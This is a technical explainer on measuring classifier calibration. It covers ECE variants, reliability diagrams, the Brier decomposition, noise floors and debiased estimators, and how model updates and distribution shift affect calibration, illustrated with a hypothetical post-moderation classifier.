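# Expected Calibration Error and the separation of aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in continually updated models

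## Confidence, calibration and models that are updated

Most modern classifiers assign a probability to each class. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the classifier is right. It matters wherever someone acts on the probability as well as on the answer. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a diagnostic system that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 70%. That figure helps a doctor only if about 70% of patients given that figure have the disease. Expected Calibration Error (ECE) is a widely used single-number summary of this agreement. Other research tries to separate uncertainty due to the data (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to what the model has not learned (epistemic). Both kinds of estimate describe one model on one population of cases, but in practice the model and the population both change.

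A discussion site uses a classifier to moderate posts. (The site and its figures are hypothetical.) For each post, the classifier outputs the probability that people find it acceptable. The site publishes posts with a high probability, removes those with a low one, and sends the rest to a human moderator. To get a correct label for a post, the site shows it to one randomly chosen reader and records the verdict. Readers' verdicts follow a norm, a shared standard of what counts as offensive, which can change over time. Most readers may find a joke offensive ten years after most of them accepted it, so the site retrains its classifier from time to time. Here, "update" means any further training that changes the parameters of a deployed model.

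### From raw scores to confidence

A neural network classifier first computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. These scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities. For scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a post gets a raw score of 1.4 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable". The exponentials are about 4.06 and 1, so the probability of "acceptable" is 4.06 / 5.06, or about 0.80. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 11.4 and 10 would give the same probability.

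Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer, normally the most probable class. If a model gives a post a 0.20 probability of being acceptable, it therefore answers "unacceptable" with confidence 0.80. The formula does not guarantee that answers given with confidence 0.80 are correct 80% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) accordingly treats softmax outputs as a heuristic notion of uncertainty, which may or may not be reliable.

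### What calibration requires

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by a condition that must hold at every level of confidence c between 0 and 1:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

If a model is calibrated, we expect 80 of 100 answers given at confidence 0.8 to be right. This probability is taken over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a model can be calibrated on one population and badly calibrated on another. Perfect calibration is unattainable in practice, and no finite sample can verify it exactly. Because confidence is continuous, hardly any two predictions share the same value, so ECE groups predictions with similar confidence.

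A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for moderation, for example if it outputs 0.80 for every post when readers accept 80% of all posts. The definition also covers only the probability of the chosen answer. Wang contrasts it with a stricter definition that requires the whole list of probabilities to match the label frequencies. Even with two classes, a classifier can meet the first definition and fail the stricter one. For example, suppose that among the posts with confidence 0.80, the classifier calls half acceptable and is right on 70% of them, and calls the other half unacceptable and is right on 90%. Its overall accuracy on these posts is 80%, which matches its confidence, but only 70% of the posts it rates "80% acceptable" are acceptable.

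Guo and colleagues cite work from 2005 that found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks, and then show that larger and more accurate networks are often overconfident, meaning that their average confidence exceeds their accuracy. They suggest that the cause is the training loss, the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower this loss further only by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, on a set of images in 100 classes, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same images rose. They do not claim to have proved the cause. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, think that overfitting is too simple an explanation, since theoretical work on very large models finds that calibration does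 not worsen steadily as parameters are added.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A confidence of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a coin toss and a word of Swahili. Before the toss, heads and tails are equally probable, and studying the coin further won't improve the prediction. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" would also give each answer a probability of 0.5, but could find the right one in a dictionary. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, a property of the data that would remain even if the model knew the true label probabilities. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from the guesser's lack of knowledge.

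On the discussion site, a sarcastic post about a politician may get a probability of 0.6 because only 60% of readers accept it. Another post may get 0.6 because it is written in slang that hardly occurs in the training data, although nearly every reader would accept it. More labelled examples would help the model with the slang but would not reduce the disagreement among readers about the sarcastic post. The difference matters if the site can hold a post back or choose which posts to send to readers for labelling. It may not matter if the site must publish or remove each post at once.

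The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely firm. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that an extra input feature can separate classes that overlapped before, and so remove uncertainty that had looked irreducible. For example, if readers of a comedy forum accept a sarcastic post and readers of a news page do not, a classifier that also receives the name of the forum faces much less randomness. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and treat the split as a modelling convention that depends on the chosen features and class of models. The formulas for the split therefore depend on those choices too.

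### Correcting confidence and building prediction sets

Recalibration uses labelled examples held out of training to adjust a trained model's confidence. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one positive number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the post with scores 1.4 and 0 has scores 0.7 and 0, and its confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.67; a T below 1 would raise it. The fitted T is the value that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood on the held-out examples. In a two-class problem, a wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 at confidence 0.99 and 1.6 at confidence 0.80, so an overconfident model ends up with T above 1. Dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order, so the chosen answers and the accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on the 100-class images from 16.53%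 to 1.26%. On a set of Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already low, it raised the ECE slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. Mattei and Loureiro point out that when the held-out sample is small, the model can get every example in it right, in which case the loss keeps falling as T shrinks and the fit pushes every confidence towards 100%. They suggest forbidding values of T below 1 as a simple guard.

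Conformal prediction leaves the probabilities unchanged and outputs a prediction set, a set of answers built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the basic procedure, which would work as follows for 90% coverage on the discussion site.

1. Set aside 500 labelled posts that the classifier never saw in training.
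2. Give each of them a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label. A high score marks a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st from the bottom as the threshold. (The rank is 90% of 501, rounded up; the extra 1 stands for the new post.)
4. For a new post, put into the set every label whose own score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.70, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A post with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 gets the single label "acceptable". A post with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels, which shows that the classifier is uncertain. Coverage is then at least 90% and, if no scores are tied, exceeds 90% by at most 1/501. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, because its sets are larger. But the guarantee applies to the average over all posts, and Angelopoulos and Bates warn that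 this simple method tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of cases as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability distribution. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. If the new post's score and the 500 held-out scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 501, so it is among the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, just over 90%. The argument requires the same scoring function for all 501 posts.

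An update breaks this argument because the 500 old scores come from the old model and the new score comes from the updated one, so the ranks are no longer equally likely. Suppose the old version gave the readers' label a probability below 0.30 in 10% of cases and the new version does so in 15%. The old threshold now yields 85% coverage, while the site still promises 90% in its documentation. A stale threshold is one that was fitted on an earlier version of a model and is still used after an update. An update could equally well push coverage above 90%. Rescoring the 500 posts with the updated model makes the argument valid again, as long as the update did not involve training on those posts and readers still judge as they did when the site collected the labels. If the posts were used in training, their scores will probably be too low, since models tend to fit their training examples better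 than new ones, and the threshold will then be too low as well.

### Kinds of update

Updates differ in where training starts and in what it optimises. Sequential fine-tuning starts from the current parameters and trains only on the newest batch of data, such as the latest month's verdicts. It need not reuse earlier batches, and each version keeps any of the previous version's errors that the new data do not correct.

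Periodic retraining restarts from an earlier point, such as a blank network or a general pretrained one, and trains on a pool of old and new data. The site must decide how long to keep old verdicts. If 90% of readers once accepted a type of joke and 30% do now, a pool with equal numbers of old and new verdicts pulls the fitted probability towards 60%, which matches neither period.

Preference training, used mainly for language models, has human raters compare pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The site might use it on a language model that explains to users why the site removed their posts. Such training aims for answers that people rate highly, which does not require that answers given with 80% confidence be right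 80% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro, citing Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), report that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, and that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning puts this calibration at risk, as does having the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

### Kinds of change in the world

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from one distribution. They write it as a product,

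P(input, label) = P(label | input) × P(input),

and the factors help to sort out what can go wrong once the assumption fails.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but readers would still judge each post the same way. A model that matched the true probability for every post would remain calibrated, but real models are often calibrated partly because their errors cancel out. Among the posts at confidence 0.80 in the earlier example, the classifier is right on 70% of those it calls acceptable and 90% of those it calls unacceptable. If the share it calls acceptable rises from half to four in five, accuracy in this group drops from 80% to 74%, though neither the model nor readers' judgments have changed. Such losses seem to be common. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under distribution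 shift.

Label shift is a change in how frequent each label is, while the distribution of posts within each class stays the same. Suppose a harassment campaign raises the share of unacceptable posts from 10% to 30%. By Bayes' rule, a post that had a 20% probability of being unacceptable now has one of about 49%. P(label | input) changes here too, but the odds of "unacceptable" rise by the same factor, about 3.9, for every post. Anyone who knows the old and new label frequencies can therefore correct all the probabilities of a model that was right before the shift.

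A third case, often called concept drift, is a changed norm, where the same post gets a different label. Readers may turn against jokes about one group while they grow more tolerant of swearing, so no common factor converts the old probabilities to the new ones. Suppose the classifier gave each of 1,000 posts a 0.80 probability of being acceptable, and readers accepted 800 of them. If readers today would reject 200 of those 800, the classifier's confidence on these posts is still 80% but its accuracy is 60%. The texts and outputs are the same as before, so a monitor that watches only those won't detect the change, and the site has to ask readers again. Even then, the cause may be hard to identify because the changes tend to happen together. One political quarrel can bring in new vocabulary, more hostile posts and a new view of which words are slurs.

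## How Expected Calibration Error is computed

To measure calibration, the discussion site needs posts that a reader has judged and that were not in the classifier's training data. Guo and colleagues compute ECE from such data in four steps.

1. For each post, record the classifier's confidence and whether its answer matches the verdict.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals of equal width, called bins, and sort the posts into them by confidence.
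3. In each bin, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence.
4. Take the absolute gap between the two, weight it by the bin's share of all posts, and add up the results.

With n posts in total and n_m of them in bin m, the formula is

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

Suppose the site tests 100 posts and groups them by confidence, using six bins. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 with only two classes, so all the posts land in the upper three bins.

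| Bin | Posts | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 20 | 0.65 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.065, or 6.5%. The absolute value removes the sign of each gap, so the total does not show that the classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two.

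If the site puts all 100 posts into one bin, the accuracy is 0.80, the mean confidence is 0.845, and the ECE falls to 0.045. It falls only because the underconfidence on 20 posts now cancels part of the overconfidence on the other 80. Pooling data from different sources can have the same effect. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026), which tests classifiers on tissue images from several medical centres, computes the calibration error separately for each held-out part of the data and then averages, because pooling parts with different cancer rates would let over- and underestimates cancel. The same could happen if the discussion site pooled posts from before and after an update.

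### Two definitions under one name

The name comes from *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, a 2015 paper on two-class problems by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht. They sorted cases into ten bins by the predicted probability of the positive class, then compared the mean probability in each bin with the share of cases that were positive. They needed the measure to compare recalibration methods. In one simulated test, a support vector machine classifier was right 99% of the time but had an ECE of 0.14, which their method reduced to 0.00 when rounded to two decimal places.

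Two years later, Guo and colleagues applied the measure to networks with up to 1,000 classes. They grouped predictions into bins by the confidence in the predicted class, using 15 bins for their main results. This version is now the usual one in machine learning.

The two versions can give different values even on a two-class problem. In the earlier example of posts at confidence 0.80, the classifier's overconfidence when it predicts "acceptable" cancels its underconfidence when it predicts "unacceptable". The 2017 version puts all these posts in one bin and gives an ECE of 0. The 2015 version puts posts with a predicted 0.80 probability of being acceptable in one bin and those with a predicted probability of 0.20 in another. Readers accept 70% of the posts in the first bin and 10% in the second, so both bins have a gap of 0.10 and the ECE is 0.10.

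It is not always clear which version a piece of software computes. TorchMetrics' *Calibration Error*, a documentation page for a Python library, describes its two-class function as a "top-label" error, which suggests the 2017 version. Its worked example has five predictions in two bins and a largest gap of 0.3167. To get that figure, one must bin the predictions by the probability of the positive class, because binning by confidence would put all five in the same bin, with a gap of 0.29.

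### Other ways to sum the gaps

Maximum calibration error, also from the 2015 paper, is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 for the 100 posts. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. Because it ignores bin size, a bin with three posts can determine it. Root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, with bins weighted as in ECE. For the 100 posts it is √0.00475, or about 0.069. It exceeds the ECE whenever the gaps differ in size, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

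With more than two classes, one must also decide which probabilities to check. Top-label calibration checks only the probability of the predicted class. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of two models that predict "no creature" for the same road image with the same probability, but divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". ECE treats the two outputs as identical, although a self-driving car may need to react to them differently.

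Class-wise calibration is assessed separately for each class. For example, of the posts given a 0.30 probability of being spam, 30% should be spam. To compute a class-wise ECE, one bins the predicted probabilities for each class, computes that class's ECE, and averages over the classes. The result is hard to compare with a top-label ECE because, with 100 classes, most of the probabilities are close to 0 and differ very little from the observed frequencies, which pulls the average down.

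Full multiclass calibration, the stricter definition, requires the whole list of probabilities to match the label frequencies among posts that get the same list. A classifier can pass the class-wise check and still fail this one. Suppose two groups of posts, equal in size, get a 0.30 probability of spam but differ in their other probabilities. If 20% of one group and 40% of the other are spam, the probability is wrong for both groups, but the errors cancel in the class-wise check for spam. Full calibration is also the hardest to test, because few posts share even roughly the same list when there are many classes.

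### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots each bin separately, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal from the lower left to the upper right marks perfect calibration. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For the 100 posts, the first bin's point lies slightly above the diagonal, at confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.70. The second lies well below it, at 0.80 and 0.70, and the third a little below it, at 0.95 and 0.90. Many diagrams use bars instead of points and shade the distance to the diagonal.

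The diagram shows whether confidence in each bin is too high or too low, which ECE does not, but it omits how many posts are in each bin. A point far from the diagonal may represent half of all posts or only two, so it helps to print a histogram of the confidences underneath. The diagram also depends on the number of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

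### What ECE leaves out

A classifier that always outputs the base rate (the overall share of acceptable posts) has an ECE of 0, useless as it is. The Brier score penalises such a classifier. It is the average squared distance between the probability p that a post is acceptable and the outcome y, which is 1 if the reader accepts the post and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Lower is better. If a post's true probability is q, the expected penalty for a prediction p is

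q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. A scoring rule is proper if the true probability always gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood are both strictly proper. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the prediction falls. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A classifier that predicts the true probability for every post could predict the base rate for all of them instead without raising its ECE. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* (2025) makes the same objection to calibration errors in general.

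The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the Brier score in 1973. Group the posts that get the same probability p_j, and let a_j be the share of group j that readers accept and a the share they accept overall. Then

Brier score = Σ_j (n_j / n)(p_j − a_j)² − Σ_j (n_j / n)(a_j − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term measures miscalibration, and equals the square of the root-mean-square calibration error if each group is one bin. The second term, resolution, measures how much the accepted share varies between groups. More resolution lowers the score, which is better. The third term, usually called "uncertainty", is the Brier score from always predicting the base rate. It describes the variation in labels before anyone looks at the posts, so it is not the aleatoric uncertainty of any one post.

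Suppose three classifiers estimate the probability that readers will accept each of 100 posts, and readers accept 80. Classifier A gives every post a probability of 0.80. Classifier B gives 80 posts a probability of 0.95, and readers accept 76 of those. It gives the other 20 a probability of 0.20, and readers accept 4. Classifier C forms the same two groups but gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.40.

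| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 92% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| C | 92% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

A and B have the same ECE, and C has the highest. The site would still prefer C to A, because C finds most of the unacceptable posts and recalibration could correct its probabilities. Recalibration can't help A find those posts, because A gives every post the same score.

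The rain forecasts show the same pattern in real data. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a version of the decomposition that, unlike Murphy's, stays exact when nearly every forecast has a different value. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.244. Two statistical methods had almost the same miscalibration (0.018 and 0.017), but the second had nearly twice the resolution (0.056 against 0.030) and scored better (0.206 against 0.232). Raw forecasts from the European weather centre's ensemble, a set of 52 parallel simulations, scored 0.266, which is worse than the base rate. Their resolution was respectable at 0.044, and without their miscalibration of 0.066 they would have scored 0.200. That figure is optimistic because the correction behind it was fitted to the same 92 days.

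Readers cannot tell from the total Brier score whether a bad result comes from poor calibration or poor resolution. It therefore makes sense to report the score with ECE or in its decomposed form, as the oral cancer paper does.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier outputs one probability per class, but a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so an evaluator has to derive a confidence in the whole answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) lists three sources that need no extra training: token probabilities, agreement among several sampled answers, and a confidence the model states in words or numbers.

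For a multiple-choice question, the token probability is the probability of the letter the model chooses. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to the letter B, 0.10 to the other valid letters combined, and 0.60 to words such as "The". The raw confidence in B is 0.30, but dividing by the total for valid letters gives 0.75. Papers report both under the same name. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compares them across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and finds that the choice changes the ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme combination, the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after the division.

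A model generates its stated confidence as text. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small open models to state their confidence after each answer. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had an ECE of 0.085 from its token probabilities and 0.625 from its stated confidence. On four easier tests, neither source of confidence was consistently better. Some replies also contain no usable number. With one prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only one of 500 film-review sentences, so an ECE computed on the readable replies would exclude the other 499.

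Stated confidence values are also coarse, since models tend to repeat a few numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 7, the average is 87, assuming the second digit is 5 either way.

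To measure confidence by agreement, the evaluator samples several answers and takes the share that match the most common one. This doesn't require token probabilities and can count different wordings as one answer. If a model would write "acceptable" half the time and "fine" 40% of the time, the token probability of "acceptable" is 0.50, but the agreement is about 0.90 when the two count as the same answer. A model that repeats the same mistake also gets high agreement. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a hybrid that takes the majority answer and averages the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. The majority answer can differ from the single answer the model would otherwise have given, so both accuracy and confidence can change.

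*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that large models trained on human feedback could often state confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. The advantage was much less consistent for Llama-2-70B-Chat than for the GPT and Claude models. Later comparisons disagreed about which measure is better, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, trace part of the disagreement to the text that precedes the answer. Using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, they held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts. After the bare question, the token score averaged 0.149 and was mostly below the accuracy. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above the accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and question set.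 The average ECE of the token scores barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because overconfidence replaced underconfidence of similar size. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change of context reversed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower ECE.

The bare question is an extreme baseline. When Kim and Kang instead used a prompt that asked only for a short answer, the effect on the ECE comparison fell from 0.287 to 0.113 and no clear reversals remained, but 0.113 is still large enough to be mistaken for the effect of an update. To compare two versions of a language model, the site should therefore use the same prompt, source of confidence and treatment of unreadable replies for both.

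## Why a measured calibration error differs from the true one

The true calibration error of a classifier is the average gap, over the whole population, between its confidence and the probability that it is right at exactly that confidence. ECE estimates this gap from a sample by grouping cases with similar confidence into bins. Chance differences between accuracy and confidence in the sample can make the estimate too high, while overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel within a bin can make it too low.

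### The noise floor

Suppose the discussion site tests a perfectly calibrated classifier, and one bin holds n posts with confidence 0.80. The classifier is right on each post with probability 0.80, but it will rarely be right on exactly 80% of this sample. If the accuracy is p and the cases are independent, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The bin therefore has

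expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance gaps can't cancel across bins. With 1,000 posts in 15 equally full bins, each bin has about 67 posts. If we assume for simplicity that p is 0.8 in every bin, the expected ECE is 3.9% even though the true error is zero. With 10,000 posts it is 1.2%. This expected value is the noise floor. It grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The 100 posts in the earlier example had an ECE of 6.5%, but by the same formula their noise floor is about 4.7%.

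The measured error is not simply the true error plus the noise. Suppose that, as before, the classifier has an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 posts, and that it is overconfident by the same amount in every bin.

| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.9% |
| 2 points | 4.2% |
| 5 points | 5.8% |
| 10 points | 10.1% |

When the true gap is large, chance widens the measured gap about as often as it narrows it, so the deviations average out. When the true gap is near zero, a deviation in either direction counts as error. A rise in the true error from 0 to 2 points therefore raises the expected ECE by only 0.3 points. Subtracting the noise floor from every reading would overcorrect the large errors, turning the 10.1% in the last row into 6.2%.

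### Errors that cancel within a bin

With unlimited data, binned ECE can be lower than the true calibration error but never higher, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, construct a classifier whose predictions are alternately too low and too high. In one version, the predictions run from 0.2 to 0.8, each is wrong by 0.2, and the direction of the error goes through 25 cycles over that range. Five equal bins would contain five whole cycles each, so the errors in every bin would cancel and no amount of test data would reveal them. Real classifiers tend to behave more smoothly than this.

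### Simulations with a known true error

Measuring how far off ECE is in practice requires classifiers whose true calibration error is known. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated such classifiers in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They started with the published outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three image collections. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence level. The two curves determine the true error, so the researchers could draw 1,000 artificial test sets at each sample size and compare the estimates with it. They used root-mean-square calibration error, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those above.

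The usual estimator, with 15 equal-width bins, was most biased for perfectly calibrated classifiers. It could still be off by 2 percentage points with 5,000 cases. With 200 cases, a measured error of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

Equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of cases, consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins. Classifiers are highly confident on most images in the easier collections, so with equal-width bins, most cases fall into the top bin and very few into the lower ones. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, a harder collection where confidences are more spread out.

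Roelofs and colleagues also propose an algorithm, ECE-sweep, that chooses the number of equal-mass bins from the data.

1. Sort the cases by confidence and split them into two bins of equal size.
2. Check that accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next.
3. If it does not, split the cases into one more bin than before and check again.
4. At the first failure, go back to the previous number of bins and compute the calibration error with it.

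The algorithm assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it treats any fall in the sample as noise. A theoretical argument supports this assumption for classifiers trained by maximum likelihood. The assumption could fail when a norm changes, for example if readers turn against a type of joke that the classifier accepts with its highest confidence.

ECE-sweep had the lowest bias on the simulated classifiers overall. On which of three recalibration methods was best, it agreed with the fitted curves for seven of the ten classifiers, while the usual ECE agreed for three. However, these tests favour ECE-sweep because it assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, as it does in all the fitted curves.

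A further simulation estimated how many cases are needed to detect miscalibration with a false-alarm rate of 5%. With fewer than 500 cases, detection was reliable only when the true error exceeded 10%. Reliably detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 cases, even with ECE-sweep.

### How many bins to use

More bins hide less error but let in more noise. For two-class problems, Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a limit on the combined effect. With n cases and B bins of equal width, the expected distance between ECE and the true error is at most

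(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n).

Here L limits how fast the true probability can change as the prediction changes. The first term covers errors that cancel within bins, and the second covers noise. Equal-mass bins have a similar bound with larger constants. In both cases, the number of bins that minimises the bound grows in proportion to the cube root of n. The bound then shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

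In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa set the number of bins to the cube root of the number of cases, rounded down, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 21 for 10,000. This is a reasonable default, but the theory doesn't show that it is the best number for a given test. For 1,000 cases in 10 bins with L = 1, the limit is 0.32, about ten times the noise floor, and L is unknown in practice. For one perfectly calibrated classifier that Roelofs and colleagues simulated, four bins or fewer worked best, because there was no calibration error for coarse bins to hide.

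### Why no estimator works for every classifier

Suppose a classifier predicts the probability that readers will accept a post, and all its predictions are close to 0.5. In one population, readers accept each post with the predicted probability, so the classifier is calibrated. In another, the prediction determines the outcome, but without any pattern. For example, readers accept every post that gets 0.5012 and reject every post that gets 0.5013. The classifier's calibration error in this population is about 0.5. A sample in which no prediction repeats looks the same in both populations, so an estimator can't be right about both.

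Chatterjee and Barber adapt a theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues to show that if the predictions can take every value in some interval around c, any estimator of the squared calibration error has a worst-case bias of at least c(1 − c)/2. This bound is 0.125 at c = 0.5, and it does not shrink as the sample grows.

The theorem rules out an estimator that is reliably accurate for all populations at some known sample size, but an estimator can still approach the true error for each fixed classifier and population as the sample grows. Chatterjee and Barber prove that theirs does. Knowing how many cases are enough requires assumptions, usually that miscalibration changes gradually with confidence. The problem also disappears when a classifier has only a few possible outputs. If a language model only ever states 80%, 90% or 95%, there are many cases at each value, so they don't need to be pooled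 with cases at neighbouring values.

Some bias is unavoidable when estimating the absolute gap. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) consider a classifier that predicts 0.5 for every post. If readers accept a share θ of all posts, the true error is |θ − 0.5|, which has a corner at θ = 0.5. The expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in θ, so it has no corners. Every estimator is therefore biased for some θ, whatever the sample size.

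### Estimators that reduce or avoid binning

Debiased ECE estimates the squared calibration error. It appeared in forecasting research in 2012, and Kumar, Liang and Ma took it up in machine learning in 2019. It subtracts an estimate of the part due to noise, accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/(n − 1), from the squared gap in each bin. In the earlier example, the bin of 30 posts had a gap of 0.10, so subtracting the noise term of 0.0072 from the squared gap of 0.0100 leaves 0.0028. The weighted total over all three bins is −0.0006, so the 100 posts provide no evidence of miscalibration. The method assumes independent cases and corrects only for noise, so it still misses errors that cancel within a bin. In the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues, it was more accurate than ECE-sweep for perfectly calibrated classifiers, but ECE-sweep had about a third less bias on the realistic ones.

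Smooth ECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces the bins with a moving average. It places each case's error, outcome minus prediction, at the position of the prediction, averages neighbouring errors with bell-shaped weights, and adds up the absolute values of these averages. The method sets the width of the bell equal to the resulting calibration error, so the user does not choose it. Smooth ECE measures a smoothed quantity related to the distance between the classifier and the nearest perfectly calibrated one, so it is not strictly an estimate of the true ECE. Errors that change sign rapidly between nearby predictions can still cancel.

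V-ECE estimates the true error by testing whether recalibration would help. For a two-class problem and the absolute gap, it works as follows.

1. Split the test cases into five parts and fit a recalibration method on four of them.
2. For each case in the fifth part, see whether recalibration raises or lowers the prediction.
3. If it raises the prediction, record the outcome minus the original prediction. If it lowers it, record the original prediction minus the outcome.
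4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth one, and average all the recorded values.

Suppose 100 posts in the fifth part have a prediction of 0.80 and readers accept 70 of them. If the recalibration method lowers these predictions, the recorded values average 0.10, the observed gap. If it wrongly raises them, the average is −0.10. Mistakes about the direction can only lower the expected result, so on average V-ECE does not exceed the true error. This guarantee assumes independent cases, and replacing negative results with zero weakens it slightly. How close V-ECE gets to the true error depends on how often the recalibration method moves predictions in the right direction.

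Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data. They fitted a separate model to the relation between predictions and outcomes, treated that model as the truth, and drew new labels from it. The classifiers were mostly well calibrated, with a median true error of 1.2%. The table gives the paper's appendix results for the absolute gap, which differ somewhat from those in the main text. The last column gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true order of eight classifiers on the same dataset.

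| Estimator | Median estimate ÷ true error | Share of estimates above the truth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 0.79 |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 0.71 |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 0.78 |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 0.66 |

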